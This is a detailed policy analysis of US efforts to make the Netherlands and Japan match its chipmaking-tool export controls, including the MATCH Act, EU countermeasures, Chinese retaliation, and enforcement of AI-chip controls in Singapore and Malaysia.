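Dutch and Japanese ministers gave security as their reason for the controls. Dutch minister Klever said, "I've made this decision for reasons of security," in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Japanese minister Nishimura told reporters in March 2023 that Japan had a responsibility to keep its technology out of military use, according to Arab News, which also mentioned Chinese military pressure on Taiwan.

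These statements are weak evidence by themselves. European law allows national controls only for public security or human rights, so a minister who acted purely to please Washington would have had to give the same explanation. Japanese law similarly ties export controls to international peace and security. The refusal to comment on talks with the Americans is equally hard to interpret, because a government might want to hide American pressure from its voters or hide its cooperation from China.

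The United States seems to have determined the timing and much of the content of the Dutch and Japanese controls. The Dutch licensed an EUV machine in 2018 and reversed the decision only after a year of American lobbying. They adopted their own framework for chip exports in 2020, so they were worried about the technology before the American rules of 2022, but they put no new controls on DUV machines in between. Japan acted only after the January 2023 talks.

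Shared concern about China helps to explain why the United States needed so little open coercion. It also helps to explain why the Netherlands supported moving its controls to the EU list, which will make them harder to abandon if American policy changes. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the two countries were "aligned" on China.

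Cost also mattered. The allies agreed to the cheaper requests and resisted the more expensive one, ending all servicing, as the earlier comparison of C with pL + S would predict. When the Dutch announced their controls in March 2023, ASML expected no material effect on its finances, according to its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). The company had more orders than it could fill and could still sell China many other machines. The direct income from servicing is modest, but if it ended, Chinese customers might stop buying even unrestricted machines from a supplier that could be forced to stop maintaining them.

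### Rewards and the Pax Silica group

The United States also offered its allies benefits. In December 2022 it put SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, on the Entity List, which made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign lasers and mirrors. CSIS thinks this probably helped to win over the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries could expect ASML and Nikon to lose sales in China, and the listing reduced the risk that SMEE would quickly take those sales. Japan also wanted American help in rebuilding its chip industry. When a reporter challenged Japan's trade minister, Nishimura, about export controls, he replied partly by describing the government's investment in the chipmaker Rapidus and its plans to work with the United States and Europe. No public document says that the United States offered this help in exchange for the controls.

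In December 2025 the State Department tried a broader approach with Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the launch in Washington, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign there.

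The members promised to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is political and does not oblige members to adopt any particular export control. It appeals to governments because it offers the prospect of investment and a secure place in an American-led supply chain. They can present membership to voters as a gain, which makes it easier to accept than a demand to stop selling to China. But a member can get much of the benefit without giving up any sales, so the group provides little leverage over a company like Tokyo Electron.

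Pax Silica did not settle the dispute over servicing. Japan was a founding member, yet ChinaTalk notes that Tokyo Electron could still service advanced Chinese factories in 2026. The United States had also become less able to negotiate a solution. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had cut back its contacts with foreign governments and lost many experienced staff, including people who had negotiated the earlier agreements. In April 2026, four months after Pax Silica launched, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would set the allies a deadline.

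## Setting allies a deadline: the MATCH Act and the response to it

Talks had not persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing Chinese chip factories, so members of Congress wrote a bill that would give the two countries a deadline. Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. Like the Battle Act of 1951, it would have officials draw up a list, wait a fixed time and then act against allies that had not adopted the list. The penalty under the Battle Act was the loss of aid, while under the MATCH Act the United States would apply its own export rules to the ally's companies.

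### The tools and factories the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has two layers. The first bans certain tools from the whole of China, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. A tool qualifies if none of those countries can make enough of it to meet 75% of their combined demand, at a quality that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would accept as readily as the market leader's product.

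Suppose Chinese factories want 200 etching machines of a certain kind each year and the other three countries want none. If Chinese toolmakers could build 150 a year that Intel or TSMC would willingly use, allies could keep selling that kind of machine. The ban would apply if the toolmakers could build only 140, or if Intel would refuse to use their machines.

Some tools are on the list regardless of the test's result, including all DUV immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching equipment, and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch rules distinguish between immersion machines by overlay, but the bill would not. It would exempt factories that foreign companies such as Samsung already run in China, as long as the factories remain foreign-owned.

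The second layer would require allies to refuse particular factories almost everything that American export law covers or could cover, down to spare parts. The factories include any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips and every plant belonging to a Chinese toolmaker. The bill also covers all plants belonging to five named companies: the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. A Hua Hong factory making simple chips for washing machines would therefore lose its foreign suppliers too.

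The Senate text goes further and includes any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of the five. Read literally, that could cover a European chipmaker's own factories because the company had a joint venture with Hua Hong. The sponsors probably wanted to catch front companies, but the wording supports the complaint that the bill is too broad.

### How an ally would match the American rules

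American officials would have 60 days after the bill became law to list the tools and factories. They would start negotiating with the allies immediately, and after 90 days would brief Congress on progress and on "positive incentives" that might help. After 150 days they would have to certify whether each ally had adopted the controls. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps.

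If the president signed the Senate version on 31 December 2026, the list would be due on 1 March 2027 and the allies' controls on 30 May, or 28 August with the extension. The Netherlands took almost 11 months to respond to the American controls of October 2022. It could move faster now because it has the legal basis it lacked then. It would probably spend most of the time deciding whether to comply.

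An ally's controls would need to have "the same practical effect" as the American rules, but would not have to copy them word for word. The Dutch could keep their own list, avoid naming China and still process licence applications, but they would have to refuse the licences, so Congress would have largely decided the outcome. A committee version of the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), explicitly provides that the United States would reimpose its controls if an ally weakened its own through "licensing administration policies or practices".

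If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would claim authority over its tools, require an American licence to service them in the listed factories, and forbid its companies from supplying those factories. American officials could do this directly, with an extraterritorial rule like the one they used against Huawei, or by restricting components. For example, they could forbid Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, from supplying a light source for any machine going to China. The House committee version also suggests removing the Netherlands' and Japan's exemptions from American rules on chipmaking tools.

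The same version covers maintenance by citing an existing American rule that bars anyone from servicing items they know are involved in an export violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

If an ally missed the deadline, American officials could still lift their controls once it adopted equivalent ones. Waiting is therefore less risky for the ally than the deadline makes it seem.

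### How the House changed the bill

The U.S. House bill, as first introduced, was slightly harsher than the Senate's and named 15 Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers or their suppliers. A milder version followed within three weeks. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the changes to objections from allies and American technology companies. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

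| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies named in the findings | 15 | 5 | None |
| Time to list tools and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for listed tools | Denied | Denied | Presumed denied |
| Licences for servicing | Denied | Denied | Required, with no stated presumption |
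| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

The committee version no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, so Hua Hong's older factories could keep buying many foreign tools. They could not buy immersion lithography machines, because that version keeps the ban on sending those anywhere in China.

The change on servicing matters most to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The original bill would have required officials to refuse every application to maintain a machine in a listed factory, while the committee version would let them approve some, perhaps to fix a safety fault or to maintain older machines. But another clause requires officials to certify each year that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that Washington and its allies must use the same standard as each other, or that applications must meet the standard in the previous clause, which is a presumption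 of denial. The second reading would restore most of the original ban.

In June the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the longer deadline and the milder servicing rule. It tells officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to list, and allows some reports to Congress to stay confidential. Confidentiality would spare an ally some embarrassment, but it would also make it easier for an administration to be lenient unnoticed.

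The two chambers also differ on how much freedom the administration would have. The House versions are close to automatic, because officials would have to list every ally that had not complied and then apply American controls to it. Under the Senate's text, officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would seriously harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Japan could hesitate to certify this. Under the Battle Act, presidents avoided punishing anyone by using waivers they could renew indefinitely. Every version of the MATCH Act allows only one short extension, so its threat is more believable than the Battle Act's, although the Senate's version is less believable than the House's.

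### Where the bill stood in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, and it was still uncertain whether the final defence bill would include it.

The MATCH Act's supporters had tried for months to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president cannot reject part of it without vetoing the whole. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the bill's Senate managers planned to include the MATCH Act along with two bills on AI chips.

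On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

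That was premature. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill was too broad and said it might slip to the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further limits on chip technology. By 7 December, Scott himself sounded less certain, saying the three bills "could" accompany the next legislation that Congress passed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

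President Trump's position matters because his administration would have to enforce the law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain with Congress, where a controversy over Nvidia chips reaching China had strengthened support for controls. But Trump has also treated export controls as negotiable with Beijing, and a law requiring new ones would leave him less to offer.

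### The arguments for and against the bill

The office of Senator Ricketts, one of the sponsors, says China uses front companies to get around the present controls, which it calls a "patchwork" of restrictions on particular companies. A ban on the whole country avoids that problem because it applies no matter who the buyer claims to be. The sponsors also have a good case for a deadline. Chinese factories bought heavily while the allies were still working out their rules, and a deadline might have prevented some of that.

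A deadline can also cause stockpiling, because Chinese factories would have months of notice before sales stopped. Every version of the bill acknowledges this risk and requires officials, before they extend the deadline, to report what they have done about it, but none bans sales in the meantime.

Some supporters also cite benefits to American industry. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Representative Baumgartner's office, Republican congressman Rich McCormick says the bill would help keep chipmaking and its jobs in the United States and among trusted partners. The House committee version would forbid an extension that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. American toolmakers have already given up this business, so they can fairly ask for equal treatment. But the clause confirms the allies'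 suspicion that the bill is partly about market share.

The Dutch government objects mainly to being overruled by the United States on export controls. In *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026), Prime Minister Rob Jetten calls the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and says it would damage American interests as well as ASML. He planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. According to a reader's summary on ChinaTalk, his trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has written to parliament that the government opposes the bill's extraterritorial reach because each country should be responsible for its own export controls. IO+ reports that Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

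European governments made the same argument about sovereignty during the pipeline dispute of 1982. The argument is a little weaker this time, because the Netherlands already restricts many of these machines and says it does so for its own security. The American and Dutch governments mostly disagree about how many licences to refuse.

ASML declined to comment on the revised bill. Its finance chief objected that a ban would encourage China's own lithography companies. The European Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other.

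Japan has said much less, though Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that Japan and the Netherlands at first declined to comment publicly. Japan relies on American protection against China, so its government may prefer to complain in private. It can also let the Dutch argue for both countries, since any change they win would probably help Tokyo Electron too.

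### What the European Union could do

The EU has two laws meant for disputes like this. The older one, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws. The EU adopted it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya.

The EU's blocking statute covers only the laws listed in its annex, so the European Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act. The European Parliament and the member states would then have two months to object. The Commission added the renewed American sanctions on Iran in June 2018, and the change took effect that August. Once a law is listed, European companies must not comply with it, and courts in the EU must not enforce foreign judgments based on it. A company that loses money because of the law can sue whoever caused the loss. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously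 damage its interests.

A case about an Iranian bank shows how hard the statute is to apply. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company, cancelled the bank's contracts soon after the American sanctions returned. The bank sued, and in 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, however, the company must prove otherwise. A court must also consider whether enforcing the statute would cost the company too much, and the Deutsche Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

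ASML would have an even stronger argument of this kind. The statute could not make Cymer ship light sources from San Diego, so ASML would face fines in Europe if it obeyed Washington and a shortage of parts if it did not. The statute would not protect the company, but it might help the Dutch government in negotiations by showing Washington that the EU was willing to resist.

The newer law, the anti-coercion instrument, is aimed at the foreign government. It has been in force since December 2023 and covers attempts to force the EU or a member state into a particular decision by restricting trade or investment, or threatening to. The MATCH Act fits that description fairly well. The process has several steps:

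1. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide whether the measure is coercion. They have eight to ten weeks, and no single country can veto the decision.
3. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government.
4. If that fails, the Commission can retaliate, normally within about six months. It can impose tariffs, shut foreign companies out of public contracts, or restrict services, investment, intellectual property or exports.

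These steps add up to about a year. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would give allies five months, or eight with extensions, and the House version would give them eight, or ten with extensions. American rules would therefore probably apply to ASML before the EU could retaliate, unless the Commission started work while the bill was still in Congress, which it could do because the instrument covers threats.

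Even then, many member states would have to accept a trade conflict with the United States to protect one Dutch company's sales to China, and some of them depend heavily on American weapons. The EU did not use the instrument in its first two years, so Washington has little reason to expect the EU to use it. Neither law would help Tokyo Electron, which is a Japanese company.

The Netherlands also has the simpler option of adopting the controls itself and keeping the power to license, as it did with two older ASML machines in September 2024. Under the MATCH Act, however, it would have much less freedom to grant licenses.

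### China's pressure on the same allies

China can also retaliate against those who comply. In July its government denounced the plan to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes as a new escalation. In Beijing's view, the United States is using its hold over foreign companies to keep a competitor poor, and China is entitled to respond by restricting goods it controls. Its recent mineral export rules borrow heavily from American export controls.

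The Netherlands has already experienced this with Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not then cover Wingtech's subsidiaries. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Under the rule, Nexperia would have lost access to American goods and technology.

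Court documents show that American officials warned the Dutch government in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. On 30 September, one day after the new rule, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's main decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a week later. The minister said he acted because the company was badly run and might move its technology to China, and he denied that the United States was behind it, but the timing makes it likely that the American rule played a part.

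China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends about 70% of them to China for packaging, so carmakers began to run out of chips within weeks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and China began to allow exports again. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

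The dispute inside the company continued. The Dutch headquarters and the Chinese factories stopped cooperating, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

The Dutch took a step that Washington wanted, and China punished them for it. Washington then gave up the rule in its own deal with Beijing. A Dutch minister who is thinking of refusing all servicing licences has to wonder whether Trump might trade away the matching American restriction a few months later. The sponsors can correctly reply that a law would be harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule, and this is one of the better arguments for passing one.

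China can apply broader pressure through its control over minerals. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to every country, and some European car-parts factories had to stop work. In October it announced a much wider version, under which a product made abroad could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up just 0.1% of its value. This resembled the American de minimis rule, which usually has a threshold of 25%. The wider Chinese rule could have covered lithography machines, which use powerful magnets to move the wafer.

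In November 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April rules. The truce behind the suspension looked fragile by late 2026. When parts of it, including the pause on the affiliates rule, expired on 10 November, the two governments extended them by only two months.

Japan is at least as exposed to Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might help defend Taiwan. That dispute was not about chipmaking tools, but it showed that China will use export controls against an American ally over a political disagreement.

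### What the Dutch stand to lose either way

In the earlier formula, an ally complies when C, its loss from complying, is less than pL + S, the expected punishment for refusing plus any side payment. The Dutch also have to count Chinese retaliation, so the left side becomes C + R, where R is the extra loss China would inflict if the Netherlands adopted the controls itself instead of Washington imposing them.

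JP Morgan's estimate of about €4.5 billion a year in lost ASML sales can serve as C. Nobody knows how China would react, so the value of R used here, €1 billion a year, is a guess. The side payment is assumed to be zero. L depends on what the Dutch think would happen to ASML if they refused.

| What happens if the Dutch refuse | L, in lost sales a year | Lowest p at which they comply, without retaliation | With €1 billion of retaliation |
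|---|---|---|---|
| The United States imposes the same controls itself | €4.5 billion | 100% | Never |
| American rules end all of ASML's Chinese business | €8.9 billion | 51% | 62% |
| ASML loses its American parts and nearly all its sales | €44.5 billion | 10% | 12% |

The earlier estimate, that a 10–20% chance of punishment should be enough, assumed a complete cut-off from American parts. The MATCH Act threatens something milder, because if the Dutch refuse, ASML would mostly lose Chinese sales that it would have lost anyway. The company would almost certainly obey the American rules to keep its supply of light sources, so the outcome in the third row should never happen. In the first row, the Dutch gain nothing by acting early. They could let Washington impose the controls and take the blame in Beijing, and adopt their own version later if they wanted the licensing power back.

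The second row is the more worrying case. American officials might refuse licences that the Dutch would have granted, or be so unpredictable that Chinese customers stopped buying from ASML altogether. If the Dutch think there is a 50% chance that the bill passes and an 80% chance that the administration then enforces it against them, p is 40%. Refusing then costs them an expected €3.6 billion a year, compared with €5.5 billion for complying, so they would need a side payment worth about €1.9 billion a year to comply.

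If the bill passed, p would rise to 80% and the expected cost of refusing to €7.1 billion, making it cheaper to comply. These probabilities are assumptions, and lost sales overstate lost profits throughout, but the probabilities fit what the Dutch government is doing. It hasn't promised anything yet and is concentrating on keeping the bill from passing.

The figures also suggest how Congress could improve its chances. Promising a compliant ally real control over its own licences, or help with Chinese retaliation, would make complying more attractive than the option in the first row. The Senate bill already asks officials to consider "positive incentives" but provides no money for them. A harsher punishment would do little, because the Dutch would doubt that the United States would cripple a company that Intel and TSMC depend on.

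## Enforcing the controls in and through allied countries

If the Netherlands and Japan adopted every control in the MATCH Act, their officials would still have to find the shipments that broke the new rules. Governments have to pay for that enforcement every year, and one that adopted the rules reluctantly may not want to spend much. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, Japan and Norway already prohibited the sale, but their trade ministries accepted false descriptions of the equipment.

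For AI chips, the United States also needs help from countries that make neither the chips nor the tools used to make them. Singapore and Malaysia import American chips, host data centres that use them and handle cargo bound for other countries. Washington wants both countries to police sales to China that break American law but may not break their own.

### What enforcement requires

A government that wants to enforce an export control needs:

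- customs officers with time to open cargo
- engineers who can tell a controlled product from a similar uncontrolled one
- company records that show who bought the product and who has it now
- officials who visit buyers to check how they use it
- penalties that cost more than the offence earns
- intelligence from other governments, which may know more about a suspicious buyer

The United States has severe penalties for illegal exports. A company can be fined up to twice the value of the sale, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. But the government has limited money for finding offenders. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $191 million for the 2025 financial year to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use export. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that staff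 shortages at the bureau could slow even the chip exports that the administration wants to encourage.

In the Netherlands and Japan, ministries decide on export licences and customs services with many other duties check the cargo, so neither country has a single export-control budget to compare with the American one.

### Machines, chips and rented computing power

How hard a control is to police depends on what officials have to watch.

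| | Lithography machines | AI chips | Remote use of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More than 300 DUV machines in Chinese factories | Hundreds of thousands in the largest data centres | No goods cross a border |
| Typical price | $150 million for the EUV machine that ASML sold in 2018 | About $400,000 for a server | Rent, often by the hour |
| Who has the best records | The manufacturer | The chip designer at first, then a chain of resellers | The data centre |
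| What the user needs afterwards | Parts and maintenance | Very little | A continuing connection |

ASML's engineers visit its machines regularly, so the company would soon notice if one disappeared, but a chip designer may never learn what happens to a chip after selling it. One ASML EUV machine costs about as much as 370 AI servers, each small enough to fit on a pallet.

Customs officers can do nothing about the remote use of chips in a data centre. But the data centre can cut off access immediately once officials discover it, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has reached China.

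Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that American chip controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

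Gregory Allen of CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's later 910C processors, which use two each. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC was willing to obey the 2020 rule, but that was not enough to enforce it, because the rule depended on the chips' end user and TSMC knew only who had ordered them.

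The United States responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Two months later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless American officials trust the designer or the companies can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

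Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them. The move came after the Sophgo case and during tariff talks with Washington, but neither government has said that the United States demanded it. The listing had little effect on TSMC, because American rules already kept it from supplying Huawei, but it gave Taiwanese officials their own grounds to investigate and punish sales that would previously have broken only American law.

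### Chips sent through Singapore and Malaysia

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers were worth about $390 million, roughly twice BIS's annual budget. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. The prosecutors chose fraud charges because Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them.

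The same difference between American and Singaporean law complicated the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments began investigating the company in 2024. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials and Singaporean law enforcement jointly checked the company in person in June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned one of the company's officers and barred her from returning to the country.

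On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore would keep investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The American decision is consistent with the police finding, because the United States can list a company over a suspected risk, while a Singaporean prosecutor has to prove a crime under Singapore's law.

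The two governments also disagree about which of them failed to help the other. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained on 12 November that the Americans had given it little assistance, and the American departments published their account of the investigation four days later. Between those dates, a Singaporean minister discussed the matter with senior officials in Washington, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). Investigators often have good reasons to keep evidence secret, but doing so makes it hard for an ally to act on it.

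Malaysia has changed its rules more than Singapore has. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, says Malaysia acted under American pressure, and the timing supports this.

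Malaysian customs officers have used the new rule. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized 30 more, worth about 12.2 million US dollars, and linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. The two seizures together were worth about 25 million US dollars.

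It is hard to know how much they missed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through South-East Asia, and examines the ownership of one importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. The Malaysian seizures were worth about half of one per cent of that amount. Nobody has shown what share of the importer's chips went to China, so this percentage does not measure how much of the smuggling was caught. But if even a small share was diverted, those chips would be worth more than the two seizures combined.

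Malaysia's rule also leaves a large gap. It controls chip exports, but Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that companies need no licence to import chips and data centres do not have to identify their users. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of Nvidia's customers in Malaysia. He asked how his officials could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

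Malaysia's government has told the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed or its six listed affiliates. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says the country will not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing there. Malaysia has a lot at stake, because data centres accounted for 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

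Banks may have put more pressure on Malaysian data centres than the government has. Teoh's banking sources said in November that lenders had paused about half of financing deals for new projects until Washington made its intentions clear. One banker said "no lender will touch you" once the United States investigates. Lenders' fear makes companies careful without American officials having to prove an offence, but it also hurts companies that have done nothing wrong.

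### Controlling remote access

The American rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to align the limits on renting AI chips with the limits on shipping them, according to BIS (2026).

The rule requires a supplier to get an American licence for chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

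"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units (989 × 16). The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is about 0.1 per cent of the computing power of the largest AI data centre known in mid-2026.

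Many existing arrangements probably exceed the American limit. Nvidia has required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A partner with 2,000 H100s could rent out 980 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, which would now be well over the American one. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable", so operators may dispute whether they broke any law before November.

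The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian cloud company will have to wait for a licence, while a qualifying American competitor in the same country can import the same chips without one, subject to reporting. American officials can check up on an American company more easily, but Malaysians may well see the exception as Europeans saw the exemption for American grain in 1982.

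Enforcing the rule requires knowing who is renting the chips. Ansari rates two sources of information as usable today. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. The software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to hide what they are doing. A cloud company also sees only its own customers' activity, and customers may not reveal who owns them. Identity checks like those that banks perform therefore matter at least as much as technical monitoring.

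### Keeping track of where chips are

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, separates three things officials may want to verify: where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. Most current proposals deal with location.

The simplest measure is a registry, a central record of each chip's owner and location. CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Such a record would help officials spot suspicious transfers, but it depends on honest reports, so someone also has to check them.

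Inspectors can visit the data centre and count the chips. Software can also check a chip's location remotely, by timing how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice as far. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, which causes false alarms, but cannot make it look closer.

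*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares these methods with others such as video inspections. It concludes that signal-based checks, supported by some physical inspections, would be the most practical system. They would have a meaningful but manageable cost, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

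American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track processors for American audits.

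The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Like the MATCH Act, it was not yet law in early December 2026 but might become part of the annual defence bill. A version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism that allowed location checks. The text offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would instead let the Commerce Department choose location checks, periodic audits, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.

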